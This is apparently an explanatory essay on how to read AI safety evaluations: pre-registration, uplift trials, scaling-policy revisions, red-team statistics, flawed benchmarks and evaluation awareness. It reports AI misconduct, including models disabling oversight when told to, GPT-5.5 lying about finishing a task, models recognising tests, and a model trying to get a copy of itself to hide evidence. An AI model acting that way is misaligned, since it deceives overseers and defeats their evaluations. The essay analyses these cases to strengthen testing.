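A public source of random numbers can also help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which an independent statistician assigned volunteers to two groups using the NIST Randomness Beacon, which publishes new random numbers at regular intervals. The researchers had registered in advance which of the beacon's time stamps they would use, so they couldn't keep redrawing the groups until they got a convenient split. Anyone can check the procedure by running their published program. A developer could select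 its held-out items from a large pool in the same way. This would prevent it from picking easy or hard items, but if it had already tested the model on the whole pool, it would have a good idea of the score to expect.

A more devious developer could register ten sealed plans, each with a different prompt or set of items, run all ten tests and reveal only the plan that cleared the model. All the documents would be genuine and correctly dated, but in the earlier 100-item example, this would clear a dangerous model 76% of the time, the same rate as picking the lowest of ten unplanned runs. Fingerprints make this easy, because outsiders can't tell that ten strings of characters all concern the same test.

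A registry could close this loophole by requiring each entry to name the model and the risk openly, even if the rest stays sealed, so that readers could count the plans. If the registry also required a final report for every plan, or opened each plan after a fixed period, a developer couldn't quietly abandon the tests that went badly. Carro and colleagues leave open which institution would run a repository for AI evaluations. Even a good repository would record only the tests that developers chose to register, so readers would still need complete logs to find unregistered runs.

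### What happened to heart trials

Some evidence from medicine suggests that registration changes results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 on. All of the later teams had registered their trials before publishing the results, and none of the earlier teams had.

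Registration would explain the drop if the earlier researchers had measured many outcomes and then presented the most successful one as their main outcome. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If all of those teams had presented that measure as their main outcome, 48% to 56% of the later trials would have counted as successes, nearly the same share as before 2000. (The range depends on whether the 12 include the two trials that succeeded anyway.) This estimate is generous, since some teams would surely have kept their original outcome.

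Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. All of their trials from after 2000 were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around that time could also be responsible. They could rule out one explanation, that newer drugs were tested against other drugs instead of placebos, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. But they concede that ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and that the institute had become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials.

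Registration also came late for most of the later trials. By Kaplan and Irvin's dates, 18 of the 25 had started before the registry opened in 2000, so those teams can only have declared their outcomes partway through. Declaring them then still limits the teams' freedom if they did so before seeing any results, but it is a weaker safeguard than depositing a plan at the start.

Low success rates are common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials, of which only 33 (28%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. The later heart trials had a lower success rate than that, but the earlier ones had a rate of 57%, which is so much higher that it looks suspicious.

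With rule-out claims the incentive is reversed, so if developers have been choosing among their safety results, registration should make alarming results more common.

### One trial, two answers

Hong and colleagues registered a safety evaluation that tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The volunteers used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus.

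The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. Yet the researchers also report that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely.

| Choice | When the researchers made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome: completing the three core tasks | Before the volunteers started | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
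| Statistical test for the main outcome | Changed during the study, before they knew who was in which group | No significant difference (P = 0.759) |
| Pass mark for the virus-production task | Lowered to a fifth of the original after the sessions ended, before they knew who was in which group | Applied to both groups |
| Pooled estimate across all five tasks | After the planned analysis | 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

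The two results partly measure different things, because completing three tasks is much harder than completing one. In the later analysis, the estimated ratio for the three core tasks together was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The researchers named the main outcome before the trial began, so they couldn't have picked it because of how it turned out. If AI help made no difference, their test had at most a 5% chance of showing a benefit. But the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people finished. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. By their calculations, if AI had raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have missed the increase 64% of the time. It would have missed an increase to about 17% in 27% of cases. By Mayo's standard, the trial is a weak test of the claim that AI doesn't help, and registering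 it in advance didn't make it stronger.

The pooled analysis is more sensitive because it uses all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between volunteers. But the researchers turned to it after the planned analysis was uninformative, and they chose its statistical model from four candidates by checking which predicted the data best. Another team might have pooled the tasks differently. The researchers reduced this concern by publishing their code and reporting that the other models gave similar pooled estimates. Even so, the interval includes the possibility of no effect, and the estimate of 1.4 is best treated as a hypothesis for another trial to test.

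The unplanned analysis still deserves attention. A team looking for reassurance could have stopped at the planned result, but this one continued and found signs of a benefit. The planned comparison and the pooled estimate also have the same upper limit, so neither rules out that AI makes success 2.6 times as likely.

One result falls between the two. On the cell-growing task, the AI group did better, by 68.8% to 55.3%, but the difference was just short of significance. Among volunteers who attended regularly, it was significant, at 79.7% to 62.5% (P = 0.025). The researchers had planned to examine each task, but they made four such comparisons without correcting for the number. If AI had no effect and the four were independent, at least one would be significant by chance about 19% of the time.

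The changes in the table show that even a careful team may not be able to keep to its plan. The researchers lowered a pass mark after the sessions had ended because, they explain, they had given volunteers too little material to reach the original one. They set the new mark to match what their own staff could achieve. They still didn't know who belonged to which group, so they couldn't tell which group the change would help. AI testers could use a similar safeguard by having someone who can't see the model's answers decide which questions are too ambiguous to count.

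### When the threshold moves

Developers can also commit in advance to what they will do if a model crosses a threshold, as Anthropic did in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stricter safeguards if, for example, a model became capable enough to help create dangerous weapons. It also included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a "binary trigger" to more flexible responses. The company now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. It also promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

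Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Hong and colleagues' trial also lagged behind new models, since it tested models from mid-2025 and appeared in February 2026.

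Anthropic also gave reasons unrelated to measurement. It said that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Ambiguous thresholds are a good reason to write clearer ones, but they don't by themselves justify dropping a promise to pause. A policy can specify what happens when the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic says it had introduced the stricter safeguards as a precaution in such cases. The argument for giving up the pause therefore depends mainly on competition and on what one company can do alone. Accepting that argument doesn't require any conclusion about how dangerous the models are.

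Critics doubt that the new arrangement will restrain Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments that it considers reasonable. He also complains that earlier requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

Readers can partly judge that complaint from Anthropic's own version history. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It extended the deadline to six months, arguing that the extra days had improved the tests and that rushing elicitation would make them worse. In May 2025, it narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.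 Anthropic called the revision minor, but it first put the standard into effect that same month.

Some changes have been hard to find. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had removed a 2023 promise that it would define its next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. The main version history didn't mention the removal, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels work, and that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4.

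A policy revision is weak evidence about a model's safety if the developer makes it long before any model comes near the threshold. It deserves more suspicion if a model has just come close and the revision makes the threshold harder to cross or the safeguard requirements easier to meet. If a developer would always move the threshold to keep its next model below it, reporting that a model is below the threshold conveys no information. Outsiders can see when a policy changed, but they rarely know which internal results the developer had at the time.

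Even clarifying a threshold can change how hard it is to reach. Version 3.0 set a threshold for AI that would compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the overall rate of AI progress or only doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April 2026 and said that the change wasn't significant. But if researchers also need more computing power, they could become twice as productive without doubling the rate of progress, so the threshold is probably harder to reach under the meaning Anthropic chose.

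In May 2026, Anthropic also revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat it had in mind. In September, after that revision, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached its higher biological threshold. Anyone comparing this verdict with earlier ones needs to know whether the old wording would have led to the same verdict. METR provided that kind of information when it changed its tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 earlier models.

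## What is ad hoc testing worth, and where do fixed tests fail?

Suppose a cooking assistant has instructions never to discuss desserts, and a tester with no plan eventually gets it to give her a recipe for lemon tart. Her transcript proves that the safeguard can fail, even if she tried forty other approaches first, because no number of attempts could get a dessert recipe from an assistant that never gives one. Selection effects can make a reassuring score meaningless, but they hardly matter when the goal is to show that a failure is possible.

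If she finds no recipe, she has proved much less. The safeguard may be sound, or she may have given up after ten minutes or not known which requests tend to work. A reader needs to know who searched, for how long, and with what skill and access. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that bugs often escape red teams, especially those with limited access or resources, so finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low. A team's findings also depend on its members, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use.

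### How much a clean result is worth

A tester who sends a fixed list of prompts and gets no harmful answers can use that clean result to calculate an upper limit on the model's rate of harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to each prompt with probability $p$, the chance that it answers all of $n$ independent prompts harmlessly is $(1-p)^n$. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts. If $p$ is 0.57%, the model has a 5% chance of answering all 520 harmlessly. A developer with a clean result can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

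| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts reveal none | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |

A bound of one in 174 on the failure rate is a good result for rude replies but a poor one for help with a weapon, since a model could fail far less often than that and still be dangerous.

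The calculation assumes independent prompts, but many sets contain variations on a few templates, so a clean result is weaker evidence. It also applies only to prompts like those in the set. Kaur compared two popular sets with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found little resemblance. But those queries came from ordinary users, and Kaur points out that the sets might still resemble real attacks. This is hard to check because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

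Experts who adapt each attempt to the model's last answer can search much more efficiently than they could with a fixed list. However, a hundred such attempts count as one trial, because each depends on the ones before it. The value of a failed attack depends on how often the same team would succeed against a weak model and against an acceptable one. In an example Kaur invented, the team would break 90% of weak models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failed attack is nine times as likely if the model is acceptable. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence, if the choice were between harm rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. But if the team would break 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, the ratio drops to 1.5.

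A developer can estimate the first percentage with a positive control, by having the team attack a model with a known weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The second percentage is harder to estimate because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

### When one failure proves less than it seems

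A failure that nobody can repeat is hard to assess. Suppose the cooking assistant gives the lemon tart recipe once and then refuses the same request 100 times. If it fails once in 1,000 attempts, 100 repeats will miss the failure 90% of the time, so the refusals cast little doubt on a failure recorded in a complete log. They cast much more doubt if the only evidence is the tester's memory, because she may have used an early version without the safeguard or mistaken a description of a tart for a recipe. A log of the model version, the settings and the whole conversation lets others check both possibilities, even if the developer has since changed the model.

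Even a test that finds a failure can be evidence that a model fails less often. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer to 520 prompts, and its true rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%. On average, a 1% rate would produce about five harmful answers and a 0.5% rate between two and three, so a single harmful answer is nearly seven times as likely at the lower rate. It still proves that the model can give a harmful answer, which may be all that matters if the harm is severe enough.

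A failure may also need interpretation, especially if the claim concerns a model's tendencies. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The anecdote alone can't show whether she invented a name for the swan or signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both.

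The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He then documented every interaction between Nim and his trainers and studied the recordings. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs, and that Nim might just be signing until he got what he wanted. The sessions were informal, but complete records made it possible to test people's claims about them.

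Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see a similar reliance on anecdote in research on scheming. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs, then gave them a chance to disable an oversight mechanism, and some did. This proves that the models can act that way under those instructions, but not that they would without them. Testing that requires a control condition with the instruction removed. Summerfield and colleagues want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

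Finally, testers may attack a version that differs from the final one. The UK institute's attack on GPT-5.5 defeated the safeguards it was given, and OpenAI then changed them. According to OpenAI's system card, a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. OpenAI reports that this version blocked all the verified high-severity attacks from its other red-teaming campaigns. That is useful evidence about known attacks, but testers would need to search again to support a claim that no new attack would work.

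### Finding what nobody thought to specify

The best argument for improvised testing is that a written test can only check for problems its designers thought of. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example from April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update did well on prepared tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them thought the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off.

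OpenAI released the update anyway, mainly because the trial users liked it. The model turned out to be sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The company later called the release "the wrong call" and promised to let qualitative judgements block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

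This case is only limited evidence for improvised testing. The testers didn't identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers have felt that something was off about a model that later caused no trouble. If they feel this before most releases, the feeling is weak evidence of a problem. A prepared test might also have caught the sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing it for some time, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured it.

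Expert testing of GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests was a clearer success. OpenAI found that the model followed its policy 92.8% and 97.5% of the time on two prepared sets of difficult cases. In six hours, the UK institute's experts developed a single method that defeated the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI gave them. The prepared sets measured how the model handled a range of difficult requests, so they couldn't reveal a new method like this. The experts might also have missed it if they had stopped after five hours.

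Prepared tests are better than ad hoc testing at detecting changes between models. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. A tester who caught GPT-5.5 lying once in conversation would have found a real fault, but wouldn't have known that it had become more common.

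Red teams sometimes also report success rates, which are easy to misread. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes manual red teaming as critical for finding new vulnerabilities, but questions when its success rates can count as measurements. If one team breaks a model in 60% of attempts and another breaks a different model in 30%, the difference may come from the teams, their targets or their definitions of success rather than from the models.

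*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls red teaming "more an evidence gathering activity than a validation/proof". It criticises a developer for planning to attack its own security measures without first explaining why those measures should be sufficient. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving the red team extra advantages to compensate for the much greater effort a real attacker might make. It also recommends separating the team from the people who built the safeguards, who may have the same blind spots. It acknowledges that although red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, researchers don't yet understand well how that difficulty relates to overall risk.

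### Faulty and leaked questions

Testers can follow a protocol exactly and still get a misleading score because the questions are bad. SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems mentioned earlier, contained flawed problems even though three experts had checked each of the 1,699 candidates from which OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of those audited.

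Some of the automatic tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One rejected any solution that lacked a function with a particular name, although programs could work without it. Others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to write.

OpenAI audited only hard problems, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, but it still amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Like the misnamed file in Intercode, these faults make models look less capable than they are.

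Contamination has the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its recorded reasoning included knowledge of a later release of the software. The checks required that knowledge, but the description didn't mention it. When OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, all three could reproduce parts of some descriptions or solutions. The problems come from public code that developers commonly use for training, so contamination could happen without anyone intending to cheat.

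OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer set's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken, so the number of faulty tasks found depends on the review procedure.

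The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can get at most 70 points from the sound ones, so at least ten of the 80 points must have come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks had checks so lenient that incomplete solutions could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

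Private questions can have just as many faults. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote and checked, and its publisher, Epoch AI, keeps nearly all of them private. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The following month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced corrections to 135 problems and the removal of 12, together 42% of the original 350.

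According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch's corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. The faulty questions had therefore distorted the scores more than the comparisons between models. A rule-out claim depends on the score itself, because the developer compares it with a pass mark. If Epoch had kept the test fixed by never changing its questions, the errors would have remained.

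Even a flawless set stops being useful for rule-out claims once models solve nearly all of it, as happened with Anthropic's research tasks.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to fix because it can occur even when the questions are sound. In Apollo's test for deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% of the questions correctly, but its reasoning showed signs of awareness in 52% of samples. In some, the model named the type of test. Across all of Apollo's tests, OpenAI reports such signs in 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex.

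The model may have scored well only because it recognised the test and did what the testers wanted. The 48% of samples in which its reasoning showed no sign of recognising the test provide a partial check. Even if every wrong answer came from those samples, the model would have answered over 99% of them correctly. This is reassuring unless the model often recognised the test without saying so in its reasoning, which Apollo's count couldn't detect.

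If a model is aware that it is being tested, testers can be unsure how to interpret any result. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI's incident reports included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR warned that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less in tests, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. It thinks traditional pre-deployment testing can't resolve this and that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

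Evaluators disagree about how much they can still learn from tests. In an open statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam said that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn much about how models behave outside the tested settings. But he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

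Improvised tests might be harder for a model to recognise because they don't follow a familiar script, but a red-teamer's requests may be as unlike an ordinary user's as scripted ones are. A model's ability to recognise tests also weakens the positive control, because a team that succeeds against a model without that ability may do worse against one that has it.

### Passing the test on the rollers

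Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of optimising for a known test. American regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that detected this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. During the test, the software kept nitrogen oxide emissions within the legal limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that these emissions could reach 40 times the limit in normal driving. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

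Researchers at West Virginia University first found the discrepancy when they put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on public roads. Two Volkswagens met the standard on the rollers but exceeded it many times over on the road, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The researchers had planned their routes and measurements rather than improvising, though they weren't looking for fraud. Their test revealed the discrepancy because it differed from the one the software was designed to detect.

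An AI developer can get a result similar to Volkswagen's without deception. If the developer keeps adjusting a model until the model passes a familiar safety test, the model may improve much more on that test than in ordinary use, and the developer might sincerely believe the score.

Since 2017, the European Union has required vehicle emissions tests on the road as well as in the laboratory. Routes, weather and traffic vary within set limits, while the measurement rules stay fixed. This makes the test harder to anticipate without letting the tester decide afterwards what counts as a pass.

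### New questions, constant scoring

Safety testers can likewise change the questions for each model while keeping the scoring constant. They write a large pool of questions, draw a new set at random for each model, and retire them after use. The new set may be easier or harder than the last one, so they also have to run some earlier models on it, as METR did when it changed its tasks.

Changing the questions between models makes comparisons less precise. With the variances assumed earlier, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 7.1 points if each model gets its own 100 questions. It can be as low as 4.5 points if both get the same questions and the same ones are difficult for both.

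Secret questions can stay useful longer, but they are hard to keep secret. A tester usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, and the developer could in principle keep them. A developer can also get access by funding the test. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Secrecy also limits outside checking, which may be one reason so many mistakes remained in FrontierMath.

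Alternatively, a government agency can hold the questions, as NIST does in its blind-data programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST plans to publish the scores on a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty.

AITE is still very small. NIST (2026) launched it in July with results from one model on three tests, and hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the first three as image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of them measures a dangerous capability, so AITE can't yet support the kind of rule-out claim developers make before a release. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Blind data protects against contamination, but a model may still detect that it is being tested, and a poor harness can still lead testers to underestimate its capabilities.

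### Exploring with a brief and a budget

Improvised testing can also produce better evidence without a script. Testers can write a brief beforehand that states what they are looking for, what would count as finding it, who will search, what access they have and when they will stop. They then choose each step freely and keep a complete log.

For the cooking assistant, the brief might give four testers ten hours each with the version customers will use, and define a failure as a dessert recipe somebody could follow. Each tester would also get a decoy assistant with a planted weakness, without knowing which assistant was which. The report could say the testers found the weakness in three of the four decoys but got no recipe from the real assistant. This is much more informative than saying experts found no problems, although a planted weakness may be easier to find than a real one.

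A second team that works without seeing the first team's notes would add more evidence. In Kaur's example with success rates of 90% and 10%, one failed attack favours an acceptable model by nine to one, and two independent failures favour it by 81 to one. The teams have to be truly independent, since two groups with the same training may overlook the same weakness.

Before a release, each tester could also record hunches about what is wrong and how serious it might be, and the developer could later compare these notes with what happened. After a few releases, OpenAI would know whether a feeling that a model was "slightly off" usually predicted trouble. Anthropic could do something similar with the staff experience it relied on to judge Opus 5. That experience amounts to a large search by skilled people, but outsiders don't know what the staff tried or whether they would have noticed a model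 that could replace them.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. With so little time, a second team or a set of decoys may take up hours that testers could have spent on the model itself. Writing a brief and keeping a log take very little time.

| Claim | Fixed and documented testing | Exploratory and documented testing | Undocumented testing |
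|---|---|---|---|
| A particular failure is possible | Yes, if the test covers it | Yes, including failures nobody expected | Only as far as readers trust the tester, but a reason to investigate |
| How often the failure happens | Yes, for similar prompts and settings | No, unless testers then repeat it under fixed conditions | No |
| One model is safer than another | Yes, with the same scoring and suitable elicitation for both | Weakly, if the same team makes an equal effort on both | No |
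| A model lacks a dangerous capability | Yes, with sound items, strong elicitation and no sign that the model is holding back | Partly, if the team has succeeded against models known to have the capability | No |
| Safeguards would stop a skilled attacker | Only for attacks like those in the test | Partly, up to the skill, time and access of the testers | No |
| No unforeseen problem exists | No | No, though a long and varied search makes one less likely | No |

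## What do developers document about their tests?

Most outsiders see only the model report, not the tester's log, however good that log is. Researchers compared several model reports with a list of what readers need to know and found large gaps even in the most detailed ones.

### A checklist for reports

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, lists criteria for reporting on benchmarks about chemical and biological weapons. It doesn't cover red teaming or uplift studies. The team revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups.

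| Group | Number of criteria | Example of what a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks the capability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, and who or what marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model the developer tested, and with which safeguards |
| Model performance | 3 | The number of runs and the margin of error |
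| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the same test |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What evidence would have led to a different conclusion |

No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, three apply if people mark the answers and three others apply if a language model does. Counting each pair of alternatives once leaves 23.

A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for meeting the complete version. Suppose the railway company tests its chatbot on 75 of its 100 journey problems. If it reports only that there were 75 problems, it earns half a point. To earn the full point, it also has to report that the original set had 100 and explain how it chose the 75. The criterion on pass marks is more demanding, with half a point for stating whether the score is strong evidence either way. For the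 full point, the company has to give the exact score ranges, justify them, and say whether it set them before or after running the test.

Only information in the developer's report counts. Even if a benchmark's original paper includes expert scores, the developer has to repeat them, because few readers will collect the evidence from several places.

STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer that asked ten easy questions once, with a clumsy prompt, could earn full marks by disclosing all of this, while a careful test can get a low grade if the developer describes it poorly. A high grade means only that readers have enough information to notice a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

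### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues, who helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship model, or too little about biological and chemical tests to grade, so the results probably overstate how well the industry as a whole documents its tests.

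For most tests, two analysts independently graded the reporting and wrote down their reasons, but only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three researchers then discussed every grade, settled a few persistent disagreements by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies' safety teams so they could object. Reed and colleagues still think reasonable people could disagree with some of the grades.

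A generous measure is to score each criterion by the best reporting on it in any of the three documents. On that measure, developers at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight. Reporting on individual tests at least partly met a smaller share. For ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, OpenAI's reporting met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. In the same report, its account of a set of long-form questions on biological risk met only 8 of 22. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23. Google's met 5 of 19, a smaller share than either OpenAI test.

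Some gaps in the documentation would have been easy to fill. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Only Google gave margins of error for its results, and it was also the only one that did not give a human score.

Google's report left out human scores, which limited what readers could learn from it. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google's earlier models on six tests and showed that the models were improving. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Even with the mismatch in the virology test, comparing the model with experts is far more useful for judging risk than comparing it with earlier models.

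None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three omissions: examples of the questions, full details of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

A sample question matters most when the test is private, because readers can't look up the questions. Anthropic's report for Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without a sample question, readers couldn't tell whether the test required the model to recall facts or to plan and reason, so they had little idea what a high or low score meant.

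It is harder to specify which results would change a conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for individual tests, and OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally, but neither explained how it would reach a verdict from mixed results. Without a rule for this, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold on three of five tests can decide afterwards that only the other two matter. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They propose that companies publish in advance a non-binding set of results that would suggest a higher risk than expected.

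### The Astra report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, more than 16 months after the o3 report. Comparing its biology section with the three omissions gives some idea of what has changed, although a STREAM grading would require scoring every criterion.

OpenAI used four tests of laboratory troubleshooting to decide whether Astra could help novices make known biological weapons, a level of capability OpenAI calls High.

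| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The thresholds are easy to interpret. Three of them are close to the 80th percentile of expert scores, and OpenAI reports that 36 experts took the virology test, 19 took ProtocolQA and 12 took TroubleshootingBench. The threshold for tacit knowledge comes from the experts' most common answer to each question. OpenAI also now runs the virology test in SecureBio's recommended format, which it didn't use for o3.

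The two score columns show why readers need to know how a developer handles refusals. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra scores well below the threshold in one column and well above it in the other, a difference of 16 questions out of 60. If none of those 16 had already been marked correct, Astra answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, or 86%, which is also above the threshold, so the cautious reading seems right. OpenAI warns that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so a large jump in the adjusted score may reflect safety training more than new knowledge.

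Three of the four adjusted scores exceeded their thresholds, and OpenAI took the precaution of treating Astra as High. OpenAI made a rule-out claim for the next level, Critical, which includes helping experts develop new threats. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four tests of biological design. It came closest on a test of predicting how well altered virus shells assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Weak elicitation is a bigger concern here than chance, because with 1,100 test items, the choice of items would typically shift the score by only about 0.02 if the items were independent.

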